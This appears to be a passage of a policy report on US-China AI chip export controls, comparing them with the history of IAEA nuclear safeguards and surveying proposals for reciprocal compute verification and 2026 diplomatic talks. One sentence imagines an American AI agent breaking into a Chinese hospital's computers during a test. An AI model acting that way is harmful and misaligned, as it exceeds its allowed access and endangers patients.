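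Cui would build on this with three commitments: neither side would add restrictions during talks, both would gradually remove existing ones, and neither would reverse that progress after a deal. The first would already have been hard to keep. China published its AI draft during the truce, and a month later BIS released its rule on remote access and the five high-risk countries. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had warned that the Chinese draft might provoke new American restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). BIS gave other reasons for its rule, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation.

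These events also support the gloomier view that both countries are making one-way checks permanent. Officials seldom want to give up a registration system once they have set it up, hired staff and begun collecting files on foreign buyers. Companies in other countries would bear much of the burden. A server maker in Malaysia could need an American licence for its chips and a Chinese permit for its motors, and would have to describe the same customer to two rival governments. Neither government would have to share what it learned with the other or with Malaysia.

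So far, the bargaining reading fits the trade restrictions better than it fits the checks. The two governments have exchanged suspensions of their restrictions, which are easy to verify because each ministry publishes its rules and exporters notice at once if shipments stop. Neither side has traded inspection rights. When the Chinese embassy objected to the Chip Security Act and two other bills in July 2026, its spokesman asked Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow reported. He did not ask for Chinese officials to see American data centres, and Cui's three commitments don't include mutual inspection.

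Retaliation could still make inspection easier to discuss. The United States has had little reason to offer China access while it could check Chinese buyers without facing a comparable demand. If Notice 61 takes effect in January, American chip factories will depend on permits from China's commerce ministry, which wants to know what they are making. Washington might then want limits on what each government may ask and how it may use the answers, and China could reasonably want the same limits on American checks. The ministry has said it favours AI talks based on equality and mutual respect, and the two governments set up an AI dialogue in September 2026. But China could decide that it gains more from its own rare-earth permit system than from an agreement that would let Americans into its data centres.

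## How American nuclear inspections became international safeguards

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let the other inspect its chips, but the United States has opened some of its nuclear sites to foreign inspectors. In the 1950s it supplied reactors and uranium to other countries on condition that American officials could inspect them. In the 1960s it began handing those inspections to the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it later let the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear plants in the United States too.

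### The inspection rights of the 1950s

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States could supply foreign civilian nuclear programmes if the buyer's government promised not to use the supplies for military purposes. The first agreements, in 1955, covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium unsuitable for weapons, so a right to occasional inspections was enough. Power reactors were more worrying because they produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. American negotiators therefore asked for much broader rights from 1956, according to papers in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), the record of a congressional hearing.

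The agreement with Japan of June 1958 is a good example. Its text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of Japan* (1958), allowed American officials to:

- review the design of reactors and other relevant equipment
- demand operating records and reports on nuclear material
- visit "all places and data necessary" to account for the material, and take their own measurements
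- require Japan to put unused material into storage that they had designated
- end the agreement and demand the material back if Japan broke the terms

Japanese officials could accompany the inspectors, but Japan got no right to inspect American reactors. The American rights also covered anything produced with American supplies. If a Japanese reactor ran on American uranium, for example, inspectors could ask about the plutonium it made. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can similarly cover a chip made in Taiwan with American technology.

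The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, usually notified a country through the embassy about three weeks before a visit. Its inspectors compared the country's records with their own, counted fuel elements and matched serial numbers against shipping papers. They also scanned some of the elements for the gamma rays that enriched uranium gives off. They usually couldn't measure the fuel inside a running reactor directly, so they relied on signs such as the reactor's power output until chemists could analyse the spent fuel.

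### Handing the inspections to the IAEA

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1965 that no country could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons alone, and that international inspections would be more efficient and objective than American ones. Senator Albert Gore said that inspecting other countries had cast the United States "somewhat in the role of a policeman", and that an international agency could do the job with less injury to national pride.

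American negotiators had planned for this from early on. The 1958 agreement with Japan already provided for talks on using the IAEA, which had come into existence the year before. But the IAEA had no general inspection system until January 1961, and the first one covered only smaller reactors. India and the Soviet Union opposed it. The Soviet government changed its mind in June 1963, mainly because it was worried about West Germany's nuclear programme, according to Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*. (David Fischer was an assistant director general of the IAEA.)

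The United States first handed inspections over to the IAEA in September 1963, almost ten years after President Eisenhower had proposed an international atomic agency. The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963, in "The World and Japan" Database), under which the IAEA would keep an inventory of American supplies in Japan and inspect everything on it. The United States suspended its own inspection rights over each item for as long as the item stayed on the inventory. It could fall back on those rights if the new arrangement failed, and it remained Japan's supplier.

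The United States lost information when the IAEA took over its inspections. The IAEA could not share what it learned with another government unless the inspected country consented. When a congressman asked whether Washington would get a complete report on inspections of an American-supplied reactor in Israel, a State Department official replied that this was "not the intention". American officials would see only what went to the IAEA's governing board, although that would include the details of any violation. If BIS handed its chip checks to an international body on similar terms, it might still learn of a violation at a data centre in Malaysia, but it would no longer see the customer lists of data centres that followed the rules.

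The 1963 agreement also placed a small obligation on the United States. If Japan sent back spent fuel containing 5 kilograms of plutonium, the United States could take that plutonium to a plant closed to inspectors only if it put at least 5 kilograms of other plutonium under IAEA safeguards.

Fischer writes that every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously to the change. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. In 1965 its inspectors came from 11 countries, including Hungary and the Soviet Union, though a government could object to a particular inspector.

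The United States used its position as supplier to overcome these objections. It renewed Israel's agreement only for short periods until Israel accepted IAEA inspections, and then offered a ten-year renewal. India was willing to have American inspectors at its planned Tarapur power station but resisted IAEA inspectors. Gore explained that some countries saw IAEA inspection as a symbol of "second-class citizenship". Congress's atomic energy committee refused to support the project until India accepted IAEA inspectors. By April 1965 the United States had concluded handover agreements for 12 countries.

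Western Europe got better terms because the United States had agreed in 1958 to let Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, apply its own safeguards to American supplies. The head of the IAEA, Sterling Cole, sent angry telegrams to Washington, but President Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about European unity. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for about 20 years.

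### The first inspections in the United States

The IAEA's statute also let a country request inspections of its own plants, though Fischer, in *Safeguards*, asked what nation "in its right mind" would do so. In 1962, the United States offered four small reactors for inspection to give the new inspectors some practice and show other governments that the system was reasonable.

In 1964 the United States added the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts to the four much smaller reactors it had already opened to IAEA inspection. Yankee could produce over 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. By May 1965 the IAEA had carried out 23 inspections at the five reactors. Two of the three inspections at Yankee were unannounced, including one by a single Argentinian inspector who arrived at the plant one morning.

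No other country had yet volunteered, which annoyed Representative William Bates. "I like a little quid pro quo", he told the hearing. Britain offered two reactors soon afterwards, but the Soviet Union was not receptive to opening one of its own.

### Johnson's offer

These gestures were not enough once governments began negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the draft, countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, while countries that already had the weapons would not have to accept inspections.

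In 1967, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members objected that inspections would interrupt work at their plants and expose industrial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. By late that year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the history that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation gives in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

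On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards were in use, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance" (Carter, 1978, *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*). Von Baeckmann, an IAEA adviser, recalls that Britain made a similar promise two days later, also with an exception for national security.

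Taking up both offers in full would have forced the IAEA to double its safeguards budget, because Britain and the United States had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear countries put together. Australia suggested that the IAEA meet the complaint more cheaply by fully inspecting only the American and British plants that had advanced designs or mattered most in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed.

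### What the 1980 agreement allowed

The United States and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement in November 1977, which took effect on 9 December 1980. The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 civilian plants. The IAEA could inspect any of them, but had to use the same methods as in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States alone decided which plants belonged on the list and could remove one at any time.

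Two hypothetical fuel factories, one in Japan and one in South Carolina, illustrate the difference. Each has IAEA inspectors and a stock of uranium. If the Japanese government took uranium from its factory to make a bomb, it would break the NPT. The American government could take uranium for the same purpose if it notified the IAEA in advance, and safeguards on that uranium would then end. In exceptional circumstances, it could remove the whole factory from the list without advance notice. Inspectors in South Carolina could therefore catch an undeclared withdrawal but could not object to a declared one.

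In early 1981 the IAEA chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection, less than 1.5 per cent of the plants on the list. A year later it chose two more fuel factories for a lighter procedure, in which the owners supplied records and design information but the IAEA made no routine inspections. It then changed its selection about every two years until 1988.

The IAEA used its few inspections sensibly. By the end of 1984, it had included every American commercial factory that made power-reactor fuel in one procedure or the other. These were the kind of plants whose foreign competitors had complained. Its inspectors also made unannounced visits to a new uranium enrichment plant in Ohio from 1983 until the government cancelled the project in 1985.

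The agreement later served a purpose its negotiators had not planned. In 1993 President Clinton promised to accept IAEA safeguards on nuclear material that the US military no longer needed, and inspectors gained access to some highly enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington state. This let the United States show that it was not putting that material back into weapons, but it still chose how much to offer.

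An Additional Protocol expanded what the United States reported and the access the IAEA could have. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977* dates the protocol's text to March 2009. In countries without nuclear weapons, such protocols help inspectors look for undeclared activities. The United States kept its national security exclusion, so inspectors could not use the protocol to search its weapons sites.

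### What the offer achieved

The State Department considers the American and British offers "instrumental" in winning over the main industrial countries. The department is judging its own government's diplomacy, but Japan and West Germany also publicly stressed the offers' importance at the time.

The timing suggests that the promise mattered more than the inspections. West Germany and the other non-nuclear Euratom members ratified the NPT in May 1975, and Japan did so in June 1976. All of them ratified more than four years before the American agreement took effect, and so before any inspector had visited an American plant under it.

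Euratom and Japan wanted more than Johnson's promise and held out for special terms in their safeguards agreements. Euratom's inspectors would spend more time at each plant than the IAEA's, and Japan could get similar treatment if its national system was as good as Euratom's. Fischer writes that these concessions were necessary for ratification.

Carter called the American willingness to accept the same safeguards "tangible evidence" of a belief that the treaty did not discriminate. The inspection methods were the same, but a West German company had to expect inspections at all its nuclear plants, while most American plants on the list were not inspected in a given year. The offer met the commercial complaint fairly well, because the IAEA concentrated on the plants with the most sensitive trade secrets. The offer was never intended to limit the American weapons programme, and it did not do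 so.

Some governments still object that the nuclear-weapon states are not under full safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace reports that non-aligned countries again demanded such safeguards at an NPT meeting in 2019.

### How well the comparison fits chips

Researchers often cite the IAEA when they discuss checks on AI chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the limits of the comparison matter as much as its lessons. It cites a study by Vermeer that compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that none was a perfect analogy.

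The nuclear and chip cases are most alike in the supplier's power. America's partners needed its nuclear supplies in the 1960s much as data centres in Malaysia need Nvidia's chips now, and Washington could again make international inspection a condition of sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement of this kind, in which members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that had passed international checks.

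American influence over nuclear buyers weakened once they could buy from other countries. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment technology. The United States got the Korean sale cancelled. France cancelled the Pakistani sale too, but only after handing over the blueprints, and the German sale went ahead. By then the main suppliers had begun meeting to agree on common export rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that governments and supplier groups, not the IAEA, are responsible for such rules, so an AI inspection body would also depend on governments to withhold chips. Huawei is already a rival supplier, and China would have little reason to join a group formed to restrict its purchases.

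Chips are easier to count than much nuclear material. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors tested their methods at a plant in New York State that was reprocessing ten tons of spent fuel from the Yankee reactor. They accounted for all but 0.3 per cent, a good result for material that workers had dissolved and pumped through pipes. The same share of 10,000 chips would be 30, and an inspector could reasonably ask where each one was.

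Undeclared chips are harder to find than undeclared nuclear material because they are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the wider debate, adds that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Counting chips would not reveal such a release.

Establishing what the chips have been doing is harder still. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that permitted and forbidden computations would leave no physical traces to distinguish them, and therefore calls for technology that monitors computing as it happens. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic and expects the main problems of checking AI training through chips to be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed.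 But this depends on preparation, including the development of secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data. Without those methods, the lack of distinguishing traces would remain a problem.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear facilities. The United States could keep inspectors out of its weapons plants and still list more than 200 civilian facilities for inspection. A large American cloud company might serve banks and the Defense Department from the same building, and could move a military job onto different chips in seconds. If one military customer were enough to exclude a data centre, the government could end up excluding most of the sites another country would want to see.

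Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this problem. Early safeguards agreements banned any "military purpose", and Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French negotiator, asked jokingly whether a reactor could supply electricity to a barracks of female soldiers. The NPT bans only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so it allows some military uses, such as ship propulsion. An AI agreement might likewise work better if it limited the size of training runs instead of banning military computing, because inspectors would not have to decide whether each customer was military.

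The United States and China have no such agreement, and this is the weakest part of the comparison. International inspectors can replace American ones without a shared treaty, as they did in Japan five years before the NPT opened for signature. But under the 1963 agreement, the IAEA only checked promises attached to particular supplies. It needed the NPT to inspect everything in the civilian programme of a country without nuclear weapons, including plants that used nothing from an American supplier. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

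The Soviet Union supported IAEA safeguards largely because it wanted a check on West Germany, which it could get without inspecting the United States. China's main concern in AI is the United States itself, so international inspectors in Malaysia would offer it much less. An American offer on the terms of 1980 would not help much either, because Washington could take a data centre off the list whenever it liked, and China still could not tell whether American companies were keeping to a limit on training.

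## Proposals for turning chip checks into a reciprocal regime

Under the nuclear agreement of 1980, the United States chose which of its own sites inspectors could visit. Researchers have since designed AI agreements under which the United States and China would both declare every large group of AI chips, whoever made or owned them. No government has adopted these designs, and some of the technology they need does not exist yet. They do show in some detail what the United States would have to accept at home in return for checks on Chinese compute.

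### Two ways to find the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They consider a government willing to spend billions of dollars on breaking the agreement in secret, a much stronger adversary than a smuggler.

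In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, each government declares its data centres and the AI chips in them, and a central regulator keeps a registry. International inspectors check a random sample of the declared chips and leave cameras behind so nobody can move chips between visits. They think a registry could be ready in less than a year if governments wanted it. The United States would have to let foreign inspectors and their cameras into American data centres.

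In the high-tech version, chips respond to timed pings. Inspectors would not need to enter the building and might learn only a chip's general location. This depends on nobody extracting a chip's secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think the most capable states could probably extract the keys from today's chips. Better-protected chips would take at least two years. A quicker option is to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip and seal both in a casing that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one or two years to develop these devices and about another year to produce and fit them.

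Each government would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the hardware. That could mean examining each other's designs and testing finished chips, so Chinese engineers might study security hardware meant for American data centres.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, goes further by drafting a treaty. Its aim is to stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until someone knows how to build it safely. The verification articles are worth reading even if one rejects that aim, because a milder limit would need many of the same checks.

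The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models, and some existing models took more than that to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. The country would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners could not move chips without 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

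The company in Virginia with 2,000 H200s, which today has no routine duty to report them, would have a cluster 125 times the size limit for undeclared clusters. It could keep its chips and building, but it would have to accept continuous monitoring of how it used them.

A technical body would coordinate the checks under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could act only if both agreed. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at one party's request. If these also required both countries' agreement, either could block an inspection on its own territory, which negotiators would need to prevent.

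The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter for national security. That might make the treaty tolerable where data centres serve both civilian and military customers, but a suspicious rival would expect cheating at those same sensitive sites.

The United States would have to give up part of its export controls as well. Sales of AI chips between treaty members would have a presumption of approval, so Nvidia could sell China the Blackwell chips that BIS now blocks, provided they went to declared sites. The controls would remain for countries outside the treaty. Inspectors would monitor chip factories on both sides, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

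Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up the American lead in AI, risks leaking secrets and currently has no political support. They suggest starting with smaller measures that build confidence and transparency.

### What the other designs share

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including both from MIRI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Only three list export controls on AI chips.

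One of the eight is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND. It arranges its checks in six layers, so that a cheat who gets past one still has to face the rest. Some checks are on the chip, some are outside it, such as electrical sensors and taps on network cables, and some depend on people, including whistleblowers. The United States would have to declare its chips, report how companies used them and let a verifier repeat some of the work.

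Another proposal comes from Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has many of the same checks but adds inspections of chip factories and official approval before training starts. An American company might therefore have to explain a training run beforehand. Their comparison covers only the technical side. In principle, either a joint American and Chinese body or an international agency could run such checks.

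### Making the location check work in both directions

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department may soon have a system for pinging American chips abroad. The system would need five changes before China could rely on it too.

**An agreed inventory.** In the American system, the chip's designer supplies the list of chips to look for, but China has no reason to trust Nvidia's list of chips in America. Each government would have to declare its own stock by serial number, owner and site, converting different models into H100 equivalents to make the totals comparable. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with records that the declaring side doesn't control, such as memory sales. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If those companies had sold enough memory for 3 million chips and the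 declarations covered 2.6 million, the gap of 400,000 would need an explanation.

Chinese officials would worry that Nvidia or the US government had kept copies of the chips' secret keys. A server in Ohio with 10,000 copied keys could answer checks for 10,000 chips that were actually running at an undeclared site. Each chip could have two keys, one in hardware approved by each government. A reply would count only if it carried signatures from both keys, so neither government could fake one alone. The second key could sit in the add-on processor that Scher and Thiergart describe.

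To guard against backdoors, the two governments could make more of these processors than they needed and let each side take apart 300 chosen at random. As with sampling chips in a warehouse, if someone had altered 1 per cent of the processors, 300 would probably include at least one of those, though the engineers would still have to recognise it.

The two governments could each run a landmark server near every declared site, instead of using the BIS-certified third party that CSET prefers. Both would contribute to the random number in each ping so that neither could prepare an answer in advance, and each would record its own response times. Beijing could tell from a quick reply to its server in Virginia that a chip was nearby, without relying on American assurances.

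Because of the AI Action Plan's objection to adversaries' technology, the Chinese server would probably have to be in a separate building. Owners who keep their chips off the internet would also need a dedicated line for the pings.

**Chips in the United States and chips made in China.** The Chip Security Act leaves out chips in the United States, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. China would have to put equivalent keys in Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to do the same for the chips Google designs for its own data centres. Many older chips could not take part without extra hardware. Inspectors would have to use cameras and seals to monitor these chips until their owners fitted the hardware or retired them.

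**A procedure for disputes.** If each country declared 2 million chips and 1 per cent missed a weekly check for innocent reasons, 20,000 chips in each country would fail to respond, far too many to treat as violations. The agreement could disregard scattered failures but let either government demand an explanation if, say, 500 chips at one site failed to respond for a week. If no good explanation came within another week, a joint team would visit. The visit should go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel it, so that the accused government could not block it alone.

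Each side would also want a penalty that worked against the other. The United States could withhold chips, but China cannot do the same because the United States doesn't depend on Chinese chips. China might insist on a right to withhold rare earths instead.

### How much of China's compute has an export record

Whether the system works depends on its coverage of Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, of which smuggled chips supplied about 660,000. The table shows three possible splits of the other 1.34 million between Chinese-made chips and lawful imports, with all amounts in H100 equivalents.

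| Assumed Chinese-made share of the 1.34 million | Lawful imports | Smuggled | Chinese-made | China's compute with a lawful export record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1,072,000 | 660,000 | 268,000 | 54% |
| 50% | 670,000 | 660,000 | 670,000 | 34% |
| 80% | 268,000 | 660,000 | 1,072,000 | 13% |

On the middle assumption, two-thirds of China's compute has no lawful export record. The Chinese-made chips alone could support six simultaneous training runs, each using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, without any American export check finding a violation. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, so these percentages are too. Even on the assumption in the top row, the checks would miss nearly half of the compute, and many of the lawful imports arrived before anyone proposed requiring chips to respond to a ping.

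China learns even less about the United States from American export records, because they leave out the chips that stay in the country, which are the ones Beijing most wants to know about.

An honest Chinese declaration would include the smuggled chips, and BIS could use their serial numbers to trace the sellers. China would probably want an amnesty before declaring them. Without one, it would have a reason to submit a false inventory at the start of the agreement.

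Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part of any such agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips and monitor known ones, but that the search for hidden chips would be the first part to fail if smaller clusters became dangerous. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI identified the buildings that hold just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It attributed 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies, 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

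*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide chips on the seabed. It is not clear that anyone could build a seabed site large enough to train a frontier model. An ordinary warehouse with 3,000 chips seems a more likely hiding place.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether a country was keeping to a limit on training. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to do things like answer customers' questions.

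Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre logs what its chips did, and inspectors rerun some of the logged jobs to check that the results match. The inspectors then add up the chip time that remains unaccounted for.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H200s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, the other 720,000 chip-hours are just enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so the data centre could have used them to break the MIRI draft's limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same gap would cover only about 1 per cent of the computation needed to break it. A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, which is a practical argument for starting with one.

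Repeating a job requires the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart would repeat jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak this material, and they call this "a tall order".

Inspectors could instead restrict the cables between chips. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering questions. If a data centre linked its chips in groups of 128 and allowed only slow connections between groups, it could still serve customers but couldn't train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. American companies could no longer switch the same chips between serving customers and training models. New methods for training across distant chips with less communication could also weaken the restriction.

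A third approach is to infer what a chip is doing from physical traces, especially its electricity use, because training tends to have a regular rhythm. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested software that first checked whether a chip was doing AI work and then whether that work was training. The software recognised 94 to 100 per cent of undisguised training. For the hardest of four disguises, it initially detected 30 to 74 per cent, depending on the setup, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers strengthened it and added another rule. These results are encouraging, but a determined government might find a disguise that the paper did not test.

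False alarms are another difficulty. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that all three detection rules classified five kinds of non-training work as training at least 97 per cent of the time, because their power patterns were so similar to those of training. Two of the rules also missed one unusual form of training about half the time. An alarm from these rules might justify asking for a data centre's logs, but it would be poor grounds for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

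Two other designs are meant to reduce the burden on the owner. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already produce. This adds very little work for the owner, but the readings come from the owner's machines, so a foreign inspector would need to know that nobody had altered them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. This second design does not address undeclared chips.

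These methods are not ready for a treaty. A November 2026 paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used measurements from one H200 to look for training hidden inside declared customer service work. An inspector would face tens of thousands of chips and an owner who had studied the method. Until the methods improve, inspectors would need more access to compensate. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity nobody could verify.

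### Whether one-way enforcement helps or harms a later agreement

One argument that American enforcement helps the prospects for a reciprocal regime is that it would test the tools. If the Commerce Department starts pinging chips in 2027, engineers will learn how often legally held chips fail to reply and how smugglers try to cheat. A treaty body could use that experience.

Cheaper tools might also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rivals. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. But the world's compute keeps growing during the pause, so each year a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier in less time, leaving less time to respond. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months.

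However, engineers designing a tool for BIS will test whether smugglers can defeat it. A treaty needs a tool that a rival government can inspect but can't defeat. If the American system gives BIS or Nvidia sole control of the keys and servers, negotiators may have to replace much of it. Designing the system to accept a second key from the start would avoid some of that work.

Enforcement also produces data. Export records, licence files and the register that the Chip Security Act permits would give negotiators a first count of chips in many countries. But companies gave BIS much of this information in confidence, so American officials could not simply hand it to China.

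Supporters can also argue that export controls keep AI chips in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart say this makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to agree to it. Inspectors would also have only a few places to watch, namely the factories and toolmakers that give Washington its leverage.

The controls are pushing China towards its own suppliers. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought that industry was "probably many years behind".

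This objection is strong against export enforcement but weaker against a treaty. Beijing had economic reasons to support its own chipmakers anyway, and a treaty would have to cover Chinese factories in any case. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors may therefore still be able to detect China's chip industry even if it escapes American control.

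Washington could use its restrictions as leverage by offering China better chips in return for inspections, as it once supplied uranium on similar terms. That offer loses value as Chinese chips improve. China would also want assurance that the chips would keep coming after it had opened its data centres, but BIS has a record of changing its rules at short notice.

Distrust is the most obvious harm. China has already treated proposed location features as evidence of a backdoor, and reports of trackers hidden in servers gave buyers a reason to look for more. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips whatever happens, so American enforcement did not create all of this suspicion. States also negotiate inspections because they don't trust each other. But one-way enforcement can damage trust in the checks themselves. If Chinese engineers see a location check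 as American spyware, they will be slow to accept the same check as part of a treaty, even with a second key.

Finally, BIS has years of experience asking to see other people's machines, but American data centre managers have had no routine practice at showing foreign officials round without exposing customers' data. Supporters of an agreement have a fairly good reply. Scher and colleagues point out that a 1998 law and Commerce Department rules already require American companies to comply with an international ban on chemical weapons. A few data centres could also volunteer for trial inspections, as some American reactors did in the 1960s. These trials could start before any treaty existed.

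### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to *Urgent* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

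The incident channel could help in an emergency. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups it created.

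The White House quickly set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An international body with power over American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could be useful, but each side could describe its methods without letting the other see a model or a chip.

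Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

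The published accounts of the two meetings mention no inspections, chip declarations or limits on compute. The incident channel comes closest to a reciprocal check, because each country would tell the other about its own AI, but each would apparently decide what to report. The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. They were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

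### Calls for limits from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. A way to verify how companies use their chips would be an obvious candidate for such a tool.

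On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next word. Better predictions give a lower perplexity.

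Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published the company's own figures and offered to work on the idea. He thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to manipulate. He also warned that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

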